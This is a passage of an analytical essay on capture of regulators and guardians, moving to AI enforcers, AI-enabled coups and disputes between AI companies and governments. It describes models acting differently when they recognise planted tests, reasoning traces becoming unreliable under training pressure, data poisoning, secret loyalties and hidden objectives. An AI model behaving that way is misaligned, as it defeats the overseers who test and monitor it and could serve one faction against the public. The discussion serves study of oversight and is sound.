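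Rotation breaks up the long relationships from which capture grows in Martimort's model. It does less against an industry-wide expectation that leniency leads to jobs, as in the model of De Chiara and Schwarz, because each new official has the same incentive. Gujarat's old audit scheme rotated auditors, but false reports were still routine. Rotation also works badly when one party controls appointments for longer than a member's term, because it gives that party more vacancies to fill.

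Emergency removal could be the fastest remedy, but it is also the easiest to abuse. If it raises the entrenched guardian's repair rate from 1% to 10% and triples the capture rate to 1.5%, the guardian spends 13% of its time captured instead of 33%. If fear of dismissal raises the capture rate to 5% instead, the share is back at 33%. Founders can reduce the abuse by requiring a stated cause, a hearing and the agreement of more than one party, and by barring whoever dismisses a member from choosing the replacement. These rules can fail if an ordinary majority can get around them, as Chávez's supporters did when they annulled judges' appointments instead of impeaching the judges.

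More frequent reviews make both repair and abolition more likely, while better evidence can make repair more likely and abolition less likely. A review that relies on legislators' opinions will tend to punish whichever guardian has annoyed them. Results from planted tests and independent re-checks make it harder to condemn a sound guardian or excuse a captured one. These results are also available during long quiet periods, when no disaster has yet shown whether the guardian is doing its job.

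## When the enforcer is an AI system

Planted tests and re-checks are expensive when the guardian is human, because somebody has to stage each test or travel to each factory. They would be far cheaper with an AI enforcer, an AI system that decides or carries out enforcement rather than advising a human who does. An AI system has no later career to protect or family to provide for, so most of the favours that win over human officials would be worthless to it.

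An AI enforcer has a controller, meaning whoever can train, instruct or update it, or switch it off. A human inspector who receives an improper order can refuse it, leak it or resign. An AI enforcer may refuse some orders too, if its developer trained it to, but the controller can change that training.

### How each route of capture changes

An AI enforcer may be built on a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from a huge amount of text. The developer trains the model and later replaces it with updated versions. The agency that uses it writes standing instructions, which the model reads before every case. The model also reads the evidence, much of which comes from the firm it is judging. Anyone who can alter the training, the updates or the standing instructions can change the decisions of every copy of the model at once.

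That changes how to calculate the cost of preventing industry capture. Suppose an agency has 200 inspectors, each responsible for one factory, and an inspector's silence is worth $50,000 to the factory's owner. If the owner has to spend two dollars to give an inspector favours worth one dollar, as in the earlier example from Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can keep each inspector honest by paying $25,000 for proof of a violation. That comes to $5 million if all 200 find one. Suppose instead that a single AI system inspects every factory. An engineer who can quietly alter it can silence all 200 reports, which is worth $10 million to the owners together, so the agency has to make honesty worth $5 million to that engineer. The total cost is the same as before if only one person can make the change. If ten engineers can each make it alone, the total is $50 million.

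The owners would have to split the cost of winning over the engineer, and by Olson's reasoning, with 200 owners, most would leave it to the others. It would be easier in an industry of two or three large firms.

Outsiders can also try to influence the data. Harvard Law School's *can chatgpt replace judges* quotes a panellist on research by Google computer scientists, who found that tampering with public web pages for as little as $60 could plant a false fact in a model's answers. Making a model consistently lenient towards one firm would be much harder, so the research shows a weakness but not that anyone could use it to capture an enforcer. A slower influence may matter more. Companies that make reactors or aircraft write much of the technical material about them, and if a model learned the subject from those documents, its answers might reflect the companies' outlook. That would be close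 to Kwak's cultural capture, but it would not depend on social ties.

Insiders can still capture an AI enforcer. It comes closer than any human guard to Plato's ideal of guardians with no gold, land or private storerooms, but the people who run it have salaries and ambitions. They would be even harder to replace than the party officials Michels described, because an agency that has dismissed its human inspectors has nobody to send to the factories if it switches the system off. Training can also leave a system with habits that nobody intended. The public loses its protection in that case too, though this isn't capture because no group brought it about.

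Factional capture could become much faster. A party that obeys the rules may need years to appoint a majority on a court with staggered terms. If the law allowed it, the same party could replace an AI enforcer with an update in a day. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers an executive who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. With human staff, he has to get many officials to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons for it, and any of them might talk. An AI system could process the same cases and write plausible reasons for all of them. (A controller might even leave the visible instructions alone and give the system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve that person's interests.)

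### A judge unmoved by sympathy

An AI enforcer may be harder to charm than a human one. In *Judge AI*, the legal scholars Posner and Saran (2025) tested a similar idea by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

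Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran could not make the model decide more like the judges by rewording its instructions, and concluded that it was a "formalist judge".

This is modest evidence that an AI enforcer would resist personal appeals. It comes from one case, a small group of judges and a model that is now old, and a sympathetic defendant is a poor stand-in for a prestigious bank. Law students who had done the same experiment also followed precedent and ignored sympathy, so the difference may be more between novices and experienced judges than between machines and people.

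*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same two scholars, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on which state's law should govern a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges in that experiment, so the earlier result about them may not generalize. The finding that the models follow the legal rule closely has held up better. Posner nonetheless thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of his April 2026 lecture.

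A formalist judge, who follows legal texts and precedents strictly, can resist a firm that relies on charm but not a faction that sets the precedents. After Bolivia's constitutional judges removed presidential term limits, a formalist judge in a lower court would have applied their ruling. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that people who hope AI will interpret a constitution objectively misunderstand both AI and constitutional interpretation. Somebody has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide which texts it treats as authoritative, and a faction would want to make those choices.

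### Testing an AI enforcer

In Rahman's contract, the owner could test her employee only by taking money from her own till. An agency could test an AI enforcer by sending it files on a thousand invented factories in an afternoon. If the system lets violators off in 1% of cases, a thousand planted violations will almost certainly reveal it. The agency can also submit the same file twice, changing only the owner's name, to see directly whether the system favours a particular firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann needed about a million patent applications to estimate such favouritism among human examiners.

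Rare favours are harder to find. If the system is lenient in only one case in 10,000, a thousand tests have about a 10% chance of catching it.

The tests are also informative only if the system treats them like real cases, and an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it lets off 1% of real violators but recognises 99 of every 100 planted tests. Only ten of the thousand tests then provide useful evidence, and the chance that they reveal the leniency falls from near certainty to about 10%. The agency would probably see a thousand clean results and trust the system far more than it should.

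Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an agency could also read that reasoning for signs of favouritism. This check can become unreliable if training penalises what the model writes. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Either way, the developers see fewer mentions of shortcuts, which looks like an improvement. Similarly, an agency that punished inspectors for writing down their doubts would see fewer doubts in its files, even if the inspectors had just as many.

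This could happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, because the penalty would apply only to the written reasoning. Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, but it becomes less useful if someone trains the model to make it look good. A controller under pressure to show clean records has a reason to do that.

Tests of ordinary cases may also say little about unusual ones. Training may shape a model's behaviour only in situations like those it covered. An enforcer could be scrupulous in the thousands of routine inspections on which its developer trained and tested it, and unreliable when a reactor fails in a way that nobody foresaw. For a guardian against rare disasters, that second case is the one that matters. (The same limit could frustrate a captor too, since training a system to favour one firm might work only in the situations the captor thought to include.)

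### Overseers who defer to the machine

The usual answer to these doubts is to put a person in charge of the machine. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, including some that courts use. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for that group of systems.

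People often fail at overseeing AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) review evidence that overseers miss a system's errors, fail to intervene effectively and sometimes add errors and biases of their own. They worry most about arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the power to prevent it. The public then wrongly believes that a human is in control.

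Overseers may also trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows that trained professionals can repeat a machine's mistakes even on a task they know how to do themselves. Because the figure is a share of errors, it doesn't show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether they would have done better alone.

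An overseer of an AI enforcer would have a further reason to defer to it. If the system is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, an overseer who approves every decision without looking is right 99.9% of the time, and his record will look excellent. Bauer, a compliance consultant, argues that people lose the ability to override a system when it works well. A regulator can confirm that an agency appointed and trained an overseer, but it can't easily tell whether he would notice the one wrong decision in a thousand.

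Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. Some people would correct individual decisions as they happen, others would look for patterns across many decisions and redesign the system if necessary, and compliance officers would enforce the rules. Looking for patterns seems the most promising against capture, because a bias towards one firm may be invisible in any single case. But adding layers also adds people who can assume that somebody else has checked.

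### How a later government learns what passes

A captor doesn't always need to change the system. In Peterson's model, the danger comes from an automated review process that works just as its founders intended, after a new government has taken over the state. It develops like this:

1. A government sends more of its decisions through an AI system. The model's output is uncertain, so officials turn it into a "pass" or a "flag" by fixing thresholds, standard reasons and records that they can defend in court.
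2. A new executive takes office and inherits the process. With some probability, this executive wants to escape the legal limits on his power.
3. He can break the law openly, but the records make that easier to detect.
4. Alternatively, he can draft an action in a legal grey area, see whether it passes, and revise it until it does. A series of such actions can weaken the limits on his power while each one remains formally lawful.

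Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what the review flags the "alignment surface". The agency needs stable criteria to defend its decisions as consistent, but stable criteria also make the result of one attempt a good predictor of the next.

The executive's chance of success depends on how often he can try. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of passing review and doing real damage, and half of these harmful actions last long enough to matter before a court reverses them. Each attempt then succeeds 0.5% of the time. If he can make 20 attempts at each of ten kinds of decision, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting him to five attempts at each would reduce it to 22%. If he keeps all 200 attempts but faster courts let only a tenth of the harmful actions last that long, it falls to 18%.

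For his main results, Peterson simplifies this search to

chance of success = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + *η* × *x* × *s*.

Here *x* is the scale of the system, such as the share of official work that goes through it, and *s* is codification, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardised the review is. The term μ₀ covers risks that exist without the system, and *η* measures how easily insiders can exploit it. If a country will tolerate a chance of success no higher than *p*, the scale has to stay below

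(−ln(1 − *p*) − μ₀)/(*η* × *s*).

Peterson does not estimate these quantities, but invented values can show how the threshold works. Let μ₀ be 0.05, *η* be 0.5 and the tolerable chance be 20%. The country then crosses the threshold when the system handles 69% of official work if codification is 0.5, or 46% if codification is 0.75.

More codification also deters open abuse, so it isn't always worse. The table covers a government that puts 60% of its work through the system, assuming that codification reduces open abuse quickly at first and then more slowly. All the figures are chances of success once an executive of this kind holds office.

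| Codification | Open abuse | Formally lawful erosion | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 12% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 24% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 30% |

The first rules and records remove most of the open abuse. Beyond about the halfway point, more codification mostly makes the boundary easier to learn. Reforms usually combine better records for outside overseers with more uniform criteria, but Peterson separates the two. In his model, better records always reduce the risk, while more uniform criteria increase it because insiders can learn them.

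A government that hands part of its enforcement to an AI system may find it hard to stop there. As the system takes on more work, human staff can no longer review every uncertain case, so the agency has to settle more of them by fixed rules. Pressure to cut costs can therefore increase both the scale of automated enforcement and its reliance on fixed rules, even if nobody decides to weaken a safeguard.

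Reversing this is difficult because later governments inherit working procedures and cannot easily start again. A democratic government that sees the danger will want to keep the records while making the criteria harder to exploit. It will stop rebuilding when the next improvement no longer seems worthwhile. Peterson shows that this can happen before the system is back below the threshold, so the system can remain weakened after a temporary budget crisis has ended.

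Peterson considers the objection that clearer rules shrink the grey area itself. He accepts that if they shrink it fast enough, the danger from extra codification disappears. A different problem is that an executive who controls the AI enforcer can have it retrained instead of searching for drafts that pass, as he does in the model. The executive would prefer to learn the boundary only when changing the system would need a new law or leave a trace, so the model applies best to countries that have already made tampering difficult.

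Fidesz and PiS weakened courts through legislation without AI, and insiders have always been able to learn from written procedures what they can get away with. AI seems to add speed and to remove some of the human officials who might object. Peterson suggests testing for this effect by comparing similar agencies after a change of government. If it exists, more contested actions should pass review in agencies where review is heavily automated and standardised than in those where it is not.

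### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than most countries in promising an AI guardian, but not in building one. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

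Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The head of the government that awards the contracts therefore also controlled the system that would one day police them. DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role.

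In December 2025 a special court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times (2025) reported measures against eight people. Prosecutors allege that senior officials and two businessmen decided in advance who would win contracts, inflated prices and steered the money to connected companies. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) puts the ceiling value of the 19 suspect tenders at about €59 million. Police arrested the last fugitive in August 2026. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

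These are allegations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that both agency heads faced charges but that prosecutors had indicted nobody. It also reported that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open when Diella completed a year in office.

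Diella has not evaluated the tenders in question, so the case doesn't show whether an AI enforcer would have resisted the scheme. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot overseen by AKSHI as late as February 2026. The article is about a lawsuit by the actor whose face and voice the government used for the avatar, which she says she never agreed to. In November, Rama said Albania was aiming for public procurement run entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

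The allegations suggest that an AI minister would need protection from the people who build and run it, who might be able to make it ignore evidence of corruption. If the charges are true, the officials who ran the agency would have had the access and the motive to do this. Some of the contracts were also state secrets, which would have made it hard for outsiders to check any AI system that judged them.

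An honest system might not have been enough either. Prosecutors say the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints, and in one case held a businessman against his will. An AI enforcer that compared the remaining bids fairly could still have chosen the group's company, because it could not tell from the bids who had stayed away out of fear.

### Goals that never drift

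Human guardians change partly because their members retire or die, and each generation has to learn from the last what the institution is for. Sebeok's relay of rewritten warnings was meant to cope with this over 10,000 years. AI might remove the problem. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any mental work people can) would make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

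The argument starts from digital storage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each copy of a given digit has an independent 1% chance of flipping every year. If the institution resets every copy each year to match the majority, the yearly chance of losing the original digit falls from 1% to about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. Adding more copies in more places can make the loss as unlikely as anyone wants.

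The meaning of a perfectly preserved text can still change, as happens when new judges interpret a constitution. But an institution could preserve AI systems that understand the founders' goals in detail and can apply them to cases the founders never imagined. It could also store the original versions and restart them centuries later to check whether the current ones still decide as they would. The AI systems would never age, and the institution could make as many as it needed. The institution would also need enough economic and military power that no rival could overthrow it.

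Finnveden and his colleagues address what is feasible. Whether founders should want an AI guardian with preserved goals depends on how preserving those goals affects repair. In the earlier model, an ordinary guardian with a capture rate of 1% a year and a repair rate of 10% a year is captured 9% of the time. Suppose the AI guardian has a capture rate of only 0.01% a year, but whoever captures it can preserve the new goals just as well, so the repair rate falls to 0.001%. For about the first 950 years, an AI guardian that starts out uncaptured is less likely than the ordinary guardian to be captured. After 10,000 years the chance that it is captured is 61%, and in the long run it is captured 91% of the time.

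Keeping several copies of an AI system's goals doesn't protect them from a captor. Majority repair, which corrects any copy that differs from most of the others, works because accidents damage copies one at a time. Someone with authority over the system would change all the copies together, and the repair process would then overwrite any copy that still held the old goals.

The guardian might also have the wrong goals from the start. Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the goals they intend, so founders could preserve a flaw that nobody discovers for a century. If there is a 20% chance that the original goals are wrong, or that a faction chose them, a low rate of later capture does not reduce that chance. Better training methods may solve part of this problem, but they would not settle who should choose the goals.

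Even sound founders may be mistaken about what is worth protecting. A guardian built in 1800 with perfectly stable goals might still be protecting slave owners' property. Defenders of lock-in can answer that the goals could be narrow, such as preventing anyone from building one particular weapon, or could include instructions for changing them. A narrow goal seems much safer, but a guardian strong enough to enforce a narrow ban for a million years would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. If the goals include instructions for changing them, somebody must again decide when a change is legitimate.

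An AI guardian's founders therefore have to decide whether anyone will keep the power to retrain it. If someone does, the guardian can be repaired, but a captor also knows whom to target. Without that power, the civilisation has to live with whatever the first training produced. While training is as unreliable as it is now, keeping the ability to retrain seems clearly better, but the guardian will then be only as trustworthy as the people who hold that power.

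## When one party controls the enforcer's AI

If everyone who can retrain an AI guardian answers to one leader, that leader would have more complete control over the enforcer than any earlier ruler had. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume argues that the many, though always stronger, obey the few because all government depends on opinion. Even a Roman emperor, who might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

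Hume meant two kinds of opinion. Opinion of interest is people's belief that their government is useful and at least as good as any other they could easily set up. Opinion of right is the belief that certain people are entitled to power or property. The loyalty condition for armed guards covers only a narrow kind of interest, their pay and the odds of a successful coup. A well-paid guard may still refuse an order because he thinks it is illegal.

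### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He blamed the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, for paralysing the government. A majority of the Assembly's 300 members can demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to keep 151 of them from gathering to vote. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, The Korea Herald's translation of the 2025 judgment that removed him from office, he sent in soldiers by helicopter and told the special forces commander and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside.

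*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers obstructed him. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused the helicopters permission three times because nobody would clearly explain their purpose, which delayed them by 40 minutes. They arrived at 23:40 and the Assembly voted to end martial law at 01:02, so the soldiers had 82 minutes to prevent the vote instead of about two hours. Another colonel had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but kept his troops on the far side of a bridge. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent nobody. Seven military lawyers objected to a search of the election commission's servers, but troops still entered its headquarters and filmed the computers.

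The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, also held back. "I knew it would be insubordination," he says in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), adding that he told his troops not to enter the Assembly. Some soldiers broke windows and got into the main building anyway.

Many people obeyed. Won credits the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, with refusing to help arrest lawmakers. But Cho had also sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and some lawmakers had to climb a wall to get in. The Constitutional Court removed him for this a year later, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). Officers also had a reason to exaggerate their reluctance afterwards, because prosecutors were deciding whom to charge. The court that removed Yoon credited the quick vote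 to citizens' resistance as well as to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The plan was also poor, as Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) points out, and reluctant soldiers might not have been enough to stop a better one.

Both of Hume's kinds of opinion seem to have mattered. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports that Kwak called the order "clearly an illegal act", which is opinion of right. It also quotes a lawmaker who thought that troops were deliberately moving slowly, perhaps because they knew that people who joined earlier coups had been prosecuted, which would be opinion of interest. In 1996, South Korean courts convicted two former presidents over a 1979 coup.

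Yoon's bodyguards took longer to abandon him. In early January 2025 they blocked investigators from arresting him, but when the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside. In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for the obstruction and related offences, according to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reports that he has also appealed against a life sentence for the insurrection.

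### Replacing the people who might refuse

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could free a plotter from this dependence. Their report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. It has four main premises:

1. Seizing and holding power takes the cooperation of many people, and AI could do their jobs.
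2. A leader could have the AI systems that replace them made loyal to him alone.
3. If the rules forbid open loyalty to one person, somebody could build in a secret loyalty.
4. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

The second and third premises matter most once governments and armies rely on AI. The fourth could be dangerous even without that reliance, because people with far better AI than anyone else might hack an army's machines or secretly build their own weapons.

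Some invented numbers show why the first premise matters. Suppose a coup needs 20 people in key posts to obey, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI system that always obeys takes over 15 of the posts, the chance rises to 59%. Real plots can survive a few refusals, and people often refuse together, as the seven lawyers did. Both facts make a coup that relies on people more likely to succeed than 12%, but replacing some of them with the AI still raises its chances.

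But the AI system may refuse, and then the order fails at all 15 posts at once. If 15 people each had an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them would obey is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If the system's chance of obeying is lower than that, automation has made the coup harder. However, a plotter who controls the system can try the order on a private copy a thousand times, with a different justification each time, until one works, which Yoon could not do with Colonel Kim.

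No army has replaced its soldiers with machines, and none may do so for a long time. But Forethought argues that a plotter would not need to wait for full automation, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. The Korean case suggests that some of the danger could come even earlier. Several of the people who slowed Yoon down were doing desk work, such as approving flights and giving legal advice, and AI can take over desk work sooner than it can storm a building. Automating that work doesn't always help the plotter. An airspace system that required a stated purpose for every flight would also have refused the helicopters, unless somebody loyal to Yoon could override it.

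### Open and secret loyalty

An AI system can end up loyal to one leader even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In another, a popular president insists that AI systems throughout the government prioritize his directives, with only minimal legal checks. Such requests are hard to refuse because leaders already have legitimate authority, and they are even harder to refuse in an emergency.

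A leader can also manufacture the emergency. In a separate case, Yoon was charged with sending drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeal court in Seoul cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23.

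Many people will object that it would be worse to let a military AI system judge for itself whether an order is legal, because nobody elected it and it might refuse a lawful order in the middle of a war. Forethought concedes that people may be reluctant to trust a machine to make these judgements, and that it's unclear what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about the law. But acting on this objection makes the second premise more likely to come true, because an army that doesn't let its AI systems refuse orders makes them obedient to whoever gives the orders.

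The third premise is the most speculative. Forethought imagines the head of an AI company who replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until some of the later systems control weapons. Forethought acknowledges that this would have been very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, because it required a lot of technical work and the deception researchers could train into models was easy to detect.

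Later experiments make parts of the story more plausible. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) used only about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is very different from making them loyal to someone. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Forethought's chain of generations. A model with a certain preference generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picked up the preference, although the lists never mentioned it. This worked only when the two models had the same or a closely matched starting point.

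The evidence on whether auditors can detect a hidden loyalty is mixed. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. That is encouraging for auditors with full access. However, the researchers wanted a fair contest, and a company head hiding a loyalty would try to give auditors as little access as possible.

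A plotter who wants an AI to be secretly loyal to him needs that loyalty to last through years of further training, and he needs the AI to recognise him when he calls on it. He can't test the loyalty openly. For the next few years, open loyalty to an office-holder seems the more likely danger, because it requires no secrecy and can be defended with respectable arguments.

### Who gets the best models

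Forethought expected fewer companies to remain at the frontier of AI as costs rose. By April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The number of frontier companies had not shrunk by the summer of 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, names the same three as the clear American leaders and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several Chinese companies as other developers of frontier models.

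Access within each company may matter more. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, which could be a large lead if progress becomes very fast. Chief executives can also demand a version without the usual restrictions, and when AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees will be there to notice. Forethought observed in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. California has since required large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the companies write the summaries themselves.

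### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments increasingly depend on AI companies' systems, and the companies depend on governments for contracts and permission to sell. A dispute in 2026 showed how either side can use the other's dependence.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The undisputed facts appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control and that surveillance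 laws had not anticipated what AI could do.

Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance replace soldiers and analysts who might refuse an order, so the two limits directly concern Forethought's first premise. But the limits were weaker than they sound, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The next day OpenAI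 signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI said its agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it accepted wording that allowed all lawful purposes.

Forethought had counted contract terms among the protections a government could not remove by itself. That was technically right, since Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's terms. But he told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if rival suppliers refuse too.

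The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on. Two of the three appeal judges who heard the case in May seemed sympathetic to the government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one of them, Neomi Rao, said of the model, "This is a fundamental black box."

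Rao's concern resembles the fear of secret loyalties. It is reasonable, but it applies to every AI company. The government later conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, and it backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

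Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with the company on nearly every point. She thought the government did not really fear sabotage, because it had threatened to treat the company as essential a few days before banning it and had kept negotiating a contract afterwards.

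The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling stayed in effect because it concerned a separate designation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

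Nobody disputes that the department may choose another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic is much harder to justify, because it is a warning to every other supplier not to set similar limits. But Anthropic's position is awkward too, because a company that can decide which lawful orders a state's AI will carry out has become a guardian the public never appointed. Congress could have set the two limits itself, which would have answered the department's main objection.

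Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. AI companies still need these employees, so their opinions are a modest check of the kind Hume described, as long as AI does not replace them.

### A licence in all but name

The US government can also affect which models anyone can use. On 2 June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government for review. The order said it created no licensing requirement, and Just Security notes that the order cited no existing law that would have allowed one.

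Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, the public version of Mythos. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. They came back on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The administration had a respectable reason to act, because Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Export controls were available at once, whereas a new law might have taken years. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, says the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

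Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The decision seems to have followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and officials had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. Given the government's quarrel with Anthropic, Transformer could not tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or to hurt a company they disliked.

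That uncertainty is a problem even if the officials were honest. If the thresholds were public, outsiders could check whether Fable had crossed one, and whether a rival's model that crossed it got the same treatment. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it.

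On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It got approval for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility matters for Forethought's fourth premise, because a leader without his own AI company could still get exclusive access to the best models by deciding who else may use them.

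The government is now both a customer of these companies and their gatekeeper. It wants models that refuse less, and it can delay the models of a company that refuses too much. Japan had a similar conflict of interest when one ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

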